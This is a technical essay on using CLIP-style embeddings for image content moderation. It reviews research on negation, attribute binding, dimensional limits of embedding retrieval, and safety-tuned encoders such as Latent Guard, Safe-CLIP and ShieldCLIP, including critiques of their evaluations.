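Captions rarely mention what a picture doesn't show. At most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation, according to a figure cited in *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Alhamoud and colleagues therefore had a language model write new captions for about 10 million images, each naming something absent, and used an object detector to check that it was absent. They made about 30 million captions this way, plus a set of multiple-choice questions with about 40 million more. As a control, they also trained CLIP on the images' original captions.

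| Further training of CLIP | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

In the control, training on the original captions alone raised the score for retrieval with negation by 6.5 points. The negated captions added only 3.3, so most of the 10-point gain came from further training of any kind. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence that the negated captions help, because training on the original captions lowered that score. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training raised it further but lowered the scores for both kinds of retrieval by several points. The best version of CLIP in the table still chose the wrong caption almost half of the time.

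Training can also help with one kind of negation and harm another. A caption that denies something in the picture should score low, while one that denies something absent should score high. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that models trained on one kind did worse than ordinary CLIP on the other. A filter for "nudity, unless medical" has to handle both kinds, because the exception must lower the scores of medical pictures without lowering those of other nude pictures.

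### Subtracting the exception

Xiao and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and correct its score instead. Their system, CLIPGlasses, has one small network that extracts the negated concept from the text's embedding, such as "dog" from "no dog". Another network chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, depending on the text and the image. Leaving out CLIP's scale, the new score is

$$\text{score}(x)=\cos(x,d)-\lambda\,\max(\cos(x,d_{\text{neg}}),0)$$

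where $d$ is the embedding of the whole text and $d_{\text{neg}}$ that of the negated concept. If a third network detects no negation in the text, the score stays as it was. Roboflow did something similar by hand in 2021, when it subtracted each drawing's similarity to "written letters".

In the invented example above, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 would reduce the pornographic picture's score from 0.22 to 0.11 and the medical photograph's from 0.28 to 0.04. This would restore the correct ranking, although the operator would have to lower the threshold.

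CLIPGlasses chose the right caption for 96.6% of images on a test similar to its training data, where every negation follows much the same pattern. On NegBench's multiple-choice questions for COCO, it scored 34.5%, or 35.9% when the researchers trained it on a small set of more varied captions. CoN-CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for negation, scored 25.7% and 30.6%. Xiao and colleagues don't give a score for ordinary CLIP on these questions, which is a serious omission because Alhamoud and colleagues measured 39.2% for it. The two papers must have used different set-ups, since NegCLIP scored 10.2% in one and 28.6% in the other, so it is unclear whether CLIPGlasses improves on ordinary CLIP on this test. It keeps almost all of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images, scoring 53.3% on ImageNet compared with 53.9% before the correction.

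Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that neither their system nor earlier ones can handle negations of things that aren't visible, such as "not authentic". This is a large gap for content moderation, because rules about consent or satire contain no visual concept for the system to subtract.

Subtraction also lowers the score of anything that resembles the exception, so the medical setting of a pornographic scene in a doctor's office reduces its score just as it does for a real examination. *SpaceVLM* (2025) represents a negated description as a region of the embedding space instead of a single point, which would let a filter require high similarity to "nudity" and low similarity to "medical" separately. But the pornographic scene would still fall under the exception. Google's review of advertising images avoids negation by writing exceptions as separate descriptions of allowed content.

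### A claimed proof that CLIP can't be fixed

More training would not help if no arrangement of vectors could represent such rules. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, claim to prove that none can in any model that gives each image and text a single vector of length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity. They assume a perfect encoder that can put every vector in the best possible place, rather than studying what a particular encoder learns, and try to show that no placement can satisfy all of its tasks at once.

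Write $i(x)$ for the embedding of a picture of object $x$, $t(x)$ for the embedding of its name, and $x_a$ for object $x$ with attribute $a$. One requirement is that the space represents basic content, so a picture of $x$ and $y$ has to match the name of $x$ better than the name of an absent object $z$:

$$i(x,y)\cdot t(x)>i(x,y)\cdot t(z)$$

Another is attribute binding, which means keeping track of which object has which attribute. Two pictures with swapped attributes must not have the same embedding:

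$$i(x_a,y_b)\cdot i(x_b,y_a)<1$$

The argument that these two requirements conflict has three steps. It begins with what Kang and colleagues call a superposition lemma, which gives the embedding of a picture with two objects. They choose the vector $v$ that is as close as possible to both objects' own embeddings and as far as possible from those of all $M-2$ others:

$$i(x^1,x^2)=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\; v\cdot\Big(i(x^1)+i(x^2)-\sum_{j=3}^{M} i(x^j)\Big)$$

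The expression in brackets equals $2i(x^1)+2i(x^2)$ minus the sum of all $M$ embeddings. If the objects are spread evenly around the space, that sum is zero. The best embedding $v$ for the picture is then the sum of the two objects' embeddings, $i(x^1)+i(x^2)$, scaled to length 1.

Next come the attributes. A red car should stay close to other cars but move a little towards "red", so its embedding is

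$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

with a small $\delta$. The amount $p$ depends only on how close the object already is to the attribute. If $x$ and $y$ are equally close to $a$, then $p$ is the same for both, and likewise the amount $q$ for attribute $b$.

Finally, put both objects into one picture and add their embeddings:

$$i(x_a)+i(y_b)=(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)=i(x_b)+i(y_a)$$

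The sum doesn't depend on which object has which attribute, so "an armed soldier and a wounded civilian" gets the same vector as "a wounded soldier and an armed civilian". This violates the binding requirement.

### Where the proof fails

The requirements are inequalities, which many arrangements of vectors can satisfy. The superposition lemma selects only the arrangement that maximises a particular sum, but an ideal space doesn't have to maximise that sum to meet the requirements. The conclusion depends on this step, because without it the picture's embedding doesn't have to be the exact sum of its parts, and the two pairings can differ.

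A small change to the embeddings is enough to separate them. Let $S$ be the scaled sum from the lemma, which is the same for both pairings, and let $e$ be a vector of length 1 at a right angle to every other vector used so far. (If the space has no such direction left, add one dimension.) Now set

$$i(x_a,y_b)=\frac{S+0.1\,e}{\sqrt{1.01}},\qquad i(x_b,y_a)=\frac{S-0.1\,e}{\sqrt{1.01}}$$

Each picture's similarity to every object name shrinks by the same factor, so the objects in the picture still rank above the absent ones. The cosine between the two pictures is $0.99/1.01$, or about 0.98, which is less than 1, so both requirements hold.

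If the captions receive the same small component, the correct caption scores about 0.02 higher than the swapped one, a factor of seven in the odds.

Kang and colleagues added random noise to the attribute vectors and found that the similarity of the two pairings stays close to 1. This doesn't fix the proof, because they only require the similarity to be less than 1. Random noise is also a poor model of an encoder that marks each pairing consistently.

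They apply the same method to spatial relations. Three pictures show the same two objects. Picture 1 shares the objects' location in the frame with picture 2 and their left-right order with picture 3. Removing what all three embeddings have in common leaves a remainder for each picture, and picture 1's remainder should have a positive dot product with each of the other two. The researchers again maximise chosen sums and get two products with opposite signs. But the remainders $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would meet both conditions, since the first has a dot product of 1 with each of the others.

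For negation, the method places "not chair" exactly opposite "chair". "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", although most pictures fit both negated phrases. Again, another arrangement works. Give all negated texts a shared component $n$, at a right angle to the rest:

$$t(\neg x)=\frac{n-t(x)}{\sqrt2}$$

If "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of $s$, their negations now have a cosine of $(1+s)/2$, which is higher, as it should be. Each negated text still has a cosine of about −0.71 with its own object. Alhamoud and colleagues found a similar layout in an encoder trained only on text, which separates captions by object along one axis and by negation along another.

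The abstract also claims more than the proofs cover. It states that no such space can handle any two of four tasks at once: basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. The proofs cover only three of the six pairs, those that combine basic content with another task. None of them shows that attribute binding conflicts with spatial relations, for example.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about binding with its own version of the requirements. It shows that a space with $N$ dimensions can satisfy them for pictures with up to $N/2$ objects, or 256 for a CLIP model with 512 dimensions. Any proof of impossibility must therefore add a further assumption.

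### Why trained models still confuse who did what

Trained models fail at binding, whatever is possible in principle. Kang and colleagues tested whether a standard CLIP model could tell which colour belongs to which shape, and it scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Lo's explanation is that contrastive training barely rewards binding.

To tell a picture of a red car and a blue dog from the other pictures in a batch, it is usually enough to recognise a car and a dog. The order of the words matters only if the batch happens to contain "a blue car and a red dog" as well. Lo proves that for a simplified training loss, a model that ignores pairings does worse by at most

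$$(\pi+\pi')\log 2$$

plus a very small term. Here $\pi$ is the share of comparisons with a deliberately swapped caption and $\pi'$ the share in which a caption with the same words turns up by chance. If that happens once in 10,000 comparisons, the model can reduce its loss by only about 0.00007 by learning who did what to whom.

Lo also measured how far apart 18 models place two captions whose colours are swapped. The distance has an upper limit because both captions have to stay close to a neutral list of the same words. The models placed the captions only 25% to 35% as far apart as this limit allows. NegCLIP, whose training included swapped captions, came closest to the limit. However, it also differs from most of the others in how much of the model its developers retrained and on what data, so the swapped captions may not fully explain its result.

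Nested exceptions could be a more lasting problem. A rule may ban nudity unless it is medical, except where the patient is identifiable, unless the patient has agreed. Lo considers encoders that build a phrase's vector by combining the vectors of its parts, level by level. If each level combines two parts, swapping two words at depth $D$ changes the cosine by $2\times 2^{-D}$, which is 1 at depth one, 0.5 at depth two and 0.25 at depth three. Lo estimates the noise at about 0.44 with 512 dimensions, so a swap is detectable only at depths one and two.

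This limit might not apply to an encoder that builds its vectors differently, and the proof for a finite number of dimensions relies on one estimate that Lo states but doesn't prove. The limit is still a reason to split a complicated rule into separate conditions, as Meta's CLUE does, instead of putting it all in one description.

### How many dimensions every possible rule would need

One set of embeddings can also support only a limited number of different rules. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies document search, but its theorem applies equally to images.

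Suppose a platform has $n$ images with embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and a rule prohibits $k$ of them, the set $S$. A description with embedding $u_S$ separates this set with margin $\gamma$ if every prohibited image scores at least $2\gamma$ higher than every allowed one:

$$\min_{i\in S}\,u_S\cdot v_i\;\ge\;\max_{j\notin S}\,u_S\cdot v_j+2\gamma$$

The theorem says that if every possible set of $k$ images has such a description, then

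$$d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of sets of $k$ images. The proof shows that the descriptions must be far apart and then counts how many fit into the space.

1. Take two different sets, $S$ and $T$. Pick an image $i$ that is only in $S$ and an image $j$ that is only in $T$.
2. The description of $S$ scores $i$ above $j$, so $u_S\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 2\gamma$. The description of $T$ does the reverse, so $u_T\cdot(v_j-v_i)\ge 2\gamma$.
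3. Adding the two gives $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$. The vector $v_i-v_j$ has a length of at most 2, so $u_S$ and $u_T$ must be at least $2\gamma$ apart.
4. Put a ball of radius $\gamma$ around every description's embedding. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius $1+\gamma$.
5. In $d$ dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to the $d$-th power of its radius. The small balls can't have more volume in total than the large one, so $\binom{n}{k}\gamma^d\le(1+\gamma)^d$. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

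For a million images, sets of 100 and a margin of 0.1, $\ln\binom{n}{k}$ is about 1,017.8 and $\ln 11$ is about 2.398. Their ratio is 424.5, so the embeddings need at least 425 dimensions. For sets of 1,000 images, they need at least 3,296, far more than the 512 or 768 dimensions of common CLIP models.

The result depends strongly on the margin. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2 between prohibited and allowed images, which is about half the range where CLIP's similarities usually lie. With smaller margins, descriptions can be closer together, so more of them fit into the same space and the bound falls.

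| Margin $\gamma$ | Minimum dimensions for $n$ = 1,000,000 and $k$ = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 425 |
| 0.05 | 335 |
| 0.01 | 221 |
| 0.001 | 148 |

No number of dimensions would be enough, although 425 is a correct lower bound. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible margin for all sets of $k$ items is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, or 0.05 for sets of 100. It also shows that a model can get close to this margin with a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically with the number of items.

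If any positive margin is acceptable, $2k+1$ dimensions (201 here) are enough. But the margin their construction guarantees for a million images is less than $10^{-1260}$, far too small for a computer to use in practice.

### What one fixed policy needs

A policy with ten rules has to separate only ten particular sets of images, not every possible set of 100 images, most of which have nothing in common that anyone would want to prohibit. Ten dimensions are enough for this. Each image gets one coordinate per rule, with the value $1/\sqrt{10}$ if it breaks the rule and $-1/\sqrt{10}$ if it doesn't. A unit vector along a rule's coordinate then separates prohibited from allowed images with a margin of about 0.32, however many images the platform has.

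The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a contrastive filter for one fixed policy. But the ten-dimensional solution assumes that someone designs the embeddings for these ten rules, and OpenAI trained CLIP before any particular operator wrote a policy. The operator has to measure whether CLIP's existing embeddings separate prohibited images from the rest. Weller and colleagues also require perfect separation, and they don't establish how many dimensions a model needs if it may make some mistakes, as every moderation filter does.

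The theorem matters more for a company that wants one set of stored embeddings to work for any rule a customer might write. Even then, it applies only to the extent that customers' rules pick out nearly arbitrary sets of images.

### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a text dataset called LIMIT to test whether real models have trouble with many different combinations. It has 50,000 short profiles listing what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?" Exactly two profiles answer each question, and all the answers come from the same 46 people, so the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs.

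The task is trivial for a person, but the embedding models found less than 20% of the right profiles, even when they could return 100 per question. In a smaller version with only the 46 relevant profiles, the best model's top two results contained less than 60% of the right ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generative model that read all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions together, answered every question correctly. Training an embedding model on similar questions hardly helped, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the failure.

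A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain it either. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version, and the models they tested have 1,024 to 4,096. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that follow-up studies also attribute LIMIT's difficulty mainly to causes other than geometry, such as general failures of learning. It found the same on realistic search benchmarks, where models often perform far below what the arrangement of their document vectors would allow.

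The number of dimensions needed also depends on the training loss. Weller and colleagues used a loss much like CLIP's in their experiments with free vectors. They extended the results to larger collections and estimated that 512 dimensions would suffice for all pairs among about 500,000 documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with SigLIP's yes-or-no loss and needed close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents. But this experiment had no text or images to encode, and real SigLIP models still do badly on negation and binding.

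### Scoring with more than one vector

Kang and colleagues' proposed remedy is useful even though their proof fails, because trained CLIP models do lose information when they reduce a picture to one vector. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each before producing the final embedding. The researchers keep these vectors and compare every patch with every word of the text, giving a grid of up to 30 by 197 similarities. A small neural network then turns the grid into a score. For words like "left of" or "not", which don't correspond to any part of the picture, they replace the row of similarities with a fixed pattern that the network can learn to recognise.

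| Test | Guessing | CLIP | Patches and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour belongs to which shape | 25.0% | 20.2% | 39.9% |
| Which attribute belongs to which object in photographs | 50.0% | 61.8% | 68.1% |
| Where objects are in relation to each other | 25.0% | 30.5% | 63.7% |
| NegBench multiple choice, COCO | 25.0% | 41.5% | 48.6% |

The gain is largest for spatial relations, which makes sense because the grid preserves each patch's position. It is much smaller for negation. The method also made CLIP worse at ordinary recognition. For example, its accuracy at naming flowers fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. Kang and colleagues describe this loss as minimal compared with that of some generative models, but a moderation team would probably want to keep the ordinary CLIP score as well.

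Search engines use a simpler method that needs no extra network. The text has a set $Q$ of vectors and the document or image a set $D$, and the score adds up the best match for each vector in the text:

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{v\in D}\,q\cdot v$$

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that, for some patterns of which documents answer which queries, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. On LIMIT, a multi-vector model did much better than the single-vector models but was still far from solving the task.

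This method could help with "a soldier shooting a civilian" if each word's vector reflected the word's role in the sentence. It wouldn't help with "nudity, unless medical", because the score adds up the best matches, so a vector for "medical" would raise the score of a medical photograph unless the encoder had been trained to avoid this.

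## Changing the embedding space around banned concepts

A developer can also keep the list of prohibited concepts and retrain the embedding space in which the filter measures similarity. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which did not require it to place "a man gets murdered" close to "murder" and far from "a man gets kissed". Latent Guard and Disciplined Diffusion add training that does this for the prompts people type into image generators. Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and ShieldCLIP change CLIP's encoders so that prohibited pictures and texts get embeddings close to those of harmless ones.

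### Latent Guard's editable list

For *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts, such as "a man gets murdered" for "murder". The model then rewrote each prompt without the harmful part, changing this example to "a man gets kissed". This produced 32,528 unsafe training prompts and as many safe ones.

CLIP's text encoder computes a vector for every token of a prompt. Latent Guard leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a small attention layer, which uses the banned concept to decide how much each token counts. For "murder", the word "murdered" should count for a lot and "man" for little. A prompt $p$ therefore gets a different embedding $h_{p|c}$ for each concept $c$ on the list, and the filter compares it with the concept's own embedding $h_c$. In the standard form of this kind of loss, training reduces

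$$-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(h_c,\,h_{u|c})}}{e^{s\cos(h_c,\,h_{u|c})}+\sum_{n}e^{s\cos(h_c,\,h_n)}}$$

where $u$ is an unsafe prompt about $c$ and $s$ is a fixed scale. The sum runs over the safe rewrite of $u$ and all the other prompts in the batch, safe and unsafe. The safe rewrites turned out to be essential. Without them, the filter was only slightly better than chance at recognising synonyms of banned concepts.

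The finished filter blocks a prompt if its similarity to any concept on the list exceeds a threshold. The operator can ban something new, such as the name of a newly elected president, just by adding it to the list. Liu and colleagues tested this with 145 concepts that were absent from the filter's training data. About half of the test prompts were safe, so guessing would be right about half the time.

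| Method | Prompt names the concept | Prompt uses a synonym | Prompt disguises the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the listed words | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Unmodified CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model, without the list | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Latent Guard did at most one percentage point better on concepts from its training data than on concepts outside it. It took about a millisecond to check a prompt against 578 concepts, while the language model took 383 milliseconds to check a prompt.

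However, the same language model wrote the training and test prompts, so the test prompts covered new concepts in the same style. Accuracy fell to 79.4% and 70.1% on two collections from other researchers, even though Liu and colleagues set the threshold separately for each. A classifier with the same design and training prompts, but no list, scored 73.7% and 65.4%.

When the list was cut to a random half of its 578 concepts, accuracy on these collections fell sharply, to 60.0% and 62.9%. Some of the drop may come from the threshold, because the highest of 289 scores tends to be lower than the highest of 578. But the result suggests that Latent Guard recognises other wordings of a listed concept much better than it recognises concepts missing from the list. If nobody lists gore, Latent Guard could let it through, as Stable Diffusion's safety checker did.

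### Comparing a prompt with sets of examples

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, compare a prompt with many stored prompts, each labelled as benign or as belonging to a harmful category. A small added network first transforms CLIP's text embedding. The system then finds the nearest harmful and the nearest benign examples and computes the prompt's overall similarity to each set. Call these similarities $m$ and $b$. For a harmful prompt, training reduces

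$$-\log\frac{e^{m/\tau}}{e^{m/\tau}+e^{b/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, not a threshold. For a benign prompt, $m$ and $b$ change places. (The paper's main formula has minus signs, which would suit distances rather than similarities.) A second small network turns the two numbers into a safety score.

The made-up similarities below show why the benign set matters.

| Prompt | Harmful set | Benign set | Threshold of 0.60 on the harmful set | Comparison of both sets |
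|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse examining a patient's breast | 0.65 | 0.80 | Flagged | Allowed |
| A sexual scene in indirect language | 0.55 | 0.35 | Allowed | Flagged |

The benign examples compete with the harmful ones, much as "a medical procedure" competed with "graphic violence" in a label set. The operator needs examples of the exception but doesn't have to name it. If the benign set contains no medical prompts, the nurse's score against that set will probably be much lower.

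When the score indicates a harmful prompt, the system generates the picture but doesn't show it yet. It adds noise to one patch of the picture's internal representation at a time and measures how much the picture's CLIP similarity to the matched harmful examples falls. It then blurs the patches where noise lowers the similarity most. With a false alarm, the user therefore loses part of a picture instead of all of it. But the method for choosing patches always divides them into two groups, so it normally blurs something even when the whole picture is harmless.

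Another weakness is that the formulas for this step compare CLIP's image embedding with text vectors that have passed through the added network. Zhang and colleagues trained that network only on text, so nothing keeps its output comparable with image embeddings.

In the main tests, which cover only nudity, Zhang and colleagues used NudeNet, an open classifier that detects exposed body parts. Across four sets of sexual prompts, Disciplined Diffusion reduced the number of body parts that NudeNet found by 96.7% to 99.7%. The reduction was 71% to 75% for Stable Diffusion's safety checker and 34% to 48% for Safe-CLIP. These figures may overstate the performance of a system that blurs, because NudeNet could miss a blurred body that a person would still recognise. All the prompts were meant to produce nudity, so the figures also don't measure false alarms.

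### Moving unsafe content and holding safe content in place

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) uses a list of 20 kinds of harm, from hate and nudity to theft and vandalism, only to create training data. It does not check users' prompts against the list. A language model rewrote captions of ordinary photographs to include one of these harms, and an image generator then made images from the new captions. This produced 165,000 sets, each containing a safe photograph, its caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image.

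Training starts with two copies of CLIP, one that changes ($f$) and one that stays frozen ($f_0$). Let $u$ be an unsafe image and $v$ the safe photograph that belongs with it. Two of the losses are

$$-\cos\big(f(u),f_0(v)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\cos\big(f(v),f_0(v)\big)$$

The first loss pulls the unsafe image's embedding towards the original CLIP embedding of the safe image. The second keeps the safe image's embedding where it was. Captions are trained in the same way, and further losses do the same between images and captions.

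Stable Diffusion generates images from the output of CLIP's text encoder, so a developer can replace that encoder with Safe-CLIP's. A violent prompt then gets an embedding closer to that of a peaceful scene. The user receives a different picture from the one requested, with no black image or warning to indicate the change.

In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found that many of the safe counterparts were badly matched. For example, an unsafe caption describing a gun on a table next to a child was paired with one describing a cake on a table next to fruit. Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss pulls the gun caption towards the picture of the cake and away from every other safe picture in the batch, even one of a child sitting at a table with food.

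SafeR-CLIP instead picks the most similar safe caption in the whole dataset, as measured by the original CLIP, and uses that caption and its photograph as the targets. It also replaces the contrastive loss. For an unsafe image $u$ with unsafe caption $t^*$ and nearest safe caption $\hat t$, the new loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{\cos(f(u),f_0(t^*))-\cos(f(u),f_0(\hat t))}\right)$$

This pushes the image away from its own unsafe caption but no longer from other safe captions. Training begins with the pairs whose captions are most alike and adds harder pairs later.

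*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) addresses another problem with the training data. Safe-CLIP's training treated every rewritten caption and generated image as unsafe. But a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and moving that picture's embedding damages the model's representation of something harmless. ShieldCLIP uses 195,000 new sets of four, built from Latent Guard's 578 training concepts, with a separate label for each generated caption and image. Training moves only the embeddings of items labelled unsafe.

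| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs | What training moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% | Both |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% | Caption |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% | Image |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% | Neither |

Redirection makes these encoders a poor basis for a moderation filter. In one example from the ShieldCLIP paper, the vision-language model LLaVA was asked to describe a sink full of red liquid. With the original CLIP as its image encoder, it mentioned what looked like blood and a possible injury. With ShieldCLIP, it described a sink full of water with a spoon floating in it. The paper counts the second caption as a success, but a moderator looking for graphic images would want the first. A threshold filter would have the same problem, since a bloody picture whose embedding has moved towards that of a clean one should score lower against "graphic violence".

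Editing the list is also much harder than with Latent Guard. To ban a new concept, a developer has to generate captions and images for it and retrain the encoder.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Yousaf and colleagues measured how much redirection reduces ordinary recognition accuracy by using each encoder as a zero-shot classifier on 11 datasets. They also generated images from I2P, a collection of about 4,700 prompts that people had written for image generators and that tend to produce inappropriate pictures.

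| Text and image encoders | Average zero-shot accuracy | Unsafe images from I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 37.1% |
| CLIP after further training on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 34.4% |
| Safe-CLIP, retrained by Yousaf and colleagues | 52.2% | 16.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 16.0% |

The 22% accuracy loss often quoted for Safe-CLIP is 22 percentage points, or nearly 30% of the original accuracy. On a dataset of flower species, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 43.6%. Further training on safe pairs alone accounts for 7 of the 22 points, probably because 165,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes cover far less than CLIP's original data. The other 15 were lost when redirection was added, and SafeR-CLIP recovered 8 of them.

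About half of that recovery came from the new loss, which raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. Choosing the nearest safe caption added 2.2 points, and starting with the easier pairs added 1.6.

SafeR-CLIP cut the rate of unsafe images from 37.1% to 16.0%, about the same as the retrained Safe-CLIP's 16.1%, but with less damage. The retrained Safe-CLIP also did better than the original, which had a reported drop from 35.7% to 22.2% on the same prompts. Published results for "Safe-CLIP" can therefore refer to encoders that differ considerably in effectiveness.

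On the six datasets its developers used, ShieldCLIP's average accuracy is about 2 points below the original CLIP's, compared with 3 points for SafeR-CLIP and 7 for Safe-CLIP. Much of ShieldCLIP's loss is on photographs of food, where accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. Using ShieldCLIP's text encoder also worsened Stable Diffusion's images, raising their score on a standard measure of image quality from 14.7 to 17.8 (lower is better). Giving more weight to holding safe content in place would have kept the score at 15.1, but the rate of harmful images on the developers' own test prompts would have been 3.3% instead of 1.0%.

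### Filters that label data for other filters

Poppi and colleagues labelled an image generated with ShieldCLIP unsafe if it was flagged by either NudeNet or Q16, the classifier whose two vectors came from photographs with moral ratings. Yousaf and colleagues used the same two classifiers to grade SafeR-CLIP, with Q16 alone grading six of the seven categories behind the 16.0% figure. They also used both to help select images for SafeR-CLIP's new test set. Liu and colleagues had already used both to count the unsafe images that remained after Latent Guard blocked prompts.

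For SafeR-CLIP, the problem mainly affects measurement, since its training data treats every generated image as unsafe regardless of how Q16 would classify it. ShieldCLIP's training itself depends on the older classifiers' labels. Q16 could easily flag a generated picture of someone in a gas mask, as it did many gas masks in ImageNet. Training would then pull the picture's embedding towards that of the photograph it was based on, and the image encoder would learn to disregard gas masks. If both classifiers miss an extremist emblem, training treats the picture as safe and keeps its embedding in place. A test that relies on the same two classifiers would miss both errors.

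The labels from Q16 and NudeNet affect image generation less directly. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder, which those labels influence only through the losses that link captions with images. The language model Llama 3.1 decided which captions ShieldCLIP's training should move, but it also helped grade the captions that LLaVA wrote with ShieldCLIP, so the text side is circular too.

The tests on real photographs are circular in another way. Of the three sources of unsafe photographs, one is SMID, which supplied Q16's training examples, and another is a collection that includes training data for NudeNet. ShieldCLIP learned from Q16's labels, and its developers then tested it on photographs used to train Q16, so some of the good results on SMID may not carry over to other disturbing images.

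The labels also contain errors. On a sample of 1,000 generated pairs, the image labels matched the majority verdict of three people 81% of the time. At that rate, about 37,000 of the dataset's 195,000 generated images would be mislabeled by human standards. The ShieldCLIP paper acknowledges that such errors and biases may pass into the encoder.

Its developers ran two checks that don't depend on Q16 or NudeNet. First, they graded the generated images again with LlavaGuard, a policy-reading model that was not used to make the training data.

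| Encoder in Stable Diffusion, I2P prompts | Unsafe according to Q16 and NudeNet | Unsafe according to LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 38.1% | 24.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8% | 8.7% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, which is good evidence that ShieldCLIP's improvement isn't just an artefact of its labels. But the graders' results differed widely. With the original CLIP and prompts in the "hate" category, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 40.5% of the images as unsafe and LlavaGuard flagged 16.1%. For sexual prompts, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 24.1% and LlavaGuard 44.7%. LlavaGuard also isn't entirely independent of Q16, as Schramowski and Kersting helped develop both.

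In the second check, 20 people compared pairs of images without knowing which system had made them. They preferred ShieldCLIP's images for safety, and each of three competitors got only 10% to 12% of the preferences. This is the most convincing evidence for ShieldCLIP, although the prompts came from its own dataset and therefore from the same 578 concepts.

### What an independent test would need

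An independent test would have to start with images that no earlier filter had selected. If Q16 and NudeNet choose the unsafe images, the test leaves out whatever they both miss. People would then label the images under a written policy, because with only the word "unsafe" to go on, each rater would have to decide whether a gas mask or a war photograph counts. The raters should come from several countries, and the results should show where raters disagreed.

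The test would also need harmless images that resemble prohibited ones, such as medical photographs, gas masks and people in swimsuits. If a safety score counts only the harmful images that remain, a system can improve its score by removing too much. In Latent Guard's image test, for instance, a blocked prompt produced a blank image, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have had a perfect score. Zero-shot accuracy on flowers and food can reveal general damage to an encoder, but it can't show whether the encoder still distinguishes a breast examination from pornography.

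Developers' lists probably omit some prohibited concepts. Latent Guard's test on 145 new concepts did not measure the effect of such gaps, because it still gave the filter the concepts' names. Measuring that effect would require leaving the names out and checking what gets through.

Finally, different teams would have to run the same test. Yousaf and colleagues used nude photographs as search queries and found that SafeR-CLIP returned an unsafe text 10.7% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the original CLIP. In the ShieldCLIP paper's version, SafeR-CLIP returned an unsafe text 70.3% of the time, worse than the original CLIP's 65.6%. Both teams took photographs from the NudeNet collection and mixed harmless material from LAION-400M into the search results, but they used different sets of unsafe captions. A shared, fixed set of images and captions would at least remove that source of disagreement.

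## Google's review of advertising images

Disciplined Diffusion compares a prompt with harmful and benign examples. Google reviews advertising images in a similar way, but it compares them with short texts instead of examples and leaves the encoder unchanged. Luo, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions*, explain how policy experts write many descriptions of both prohibited and permitted images for each advertising rule. Though only two pages long, the paper is the best account of a large company using this method in production.

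Google reviews every ad before it runs. According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads that year.

### Earlier attempts with single descriptions

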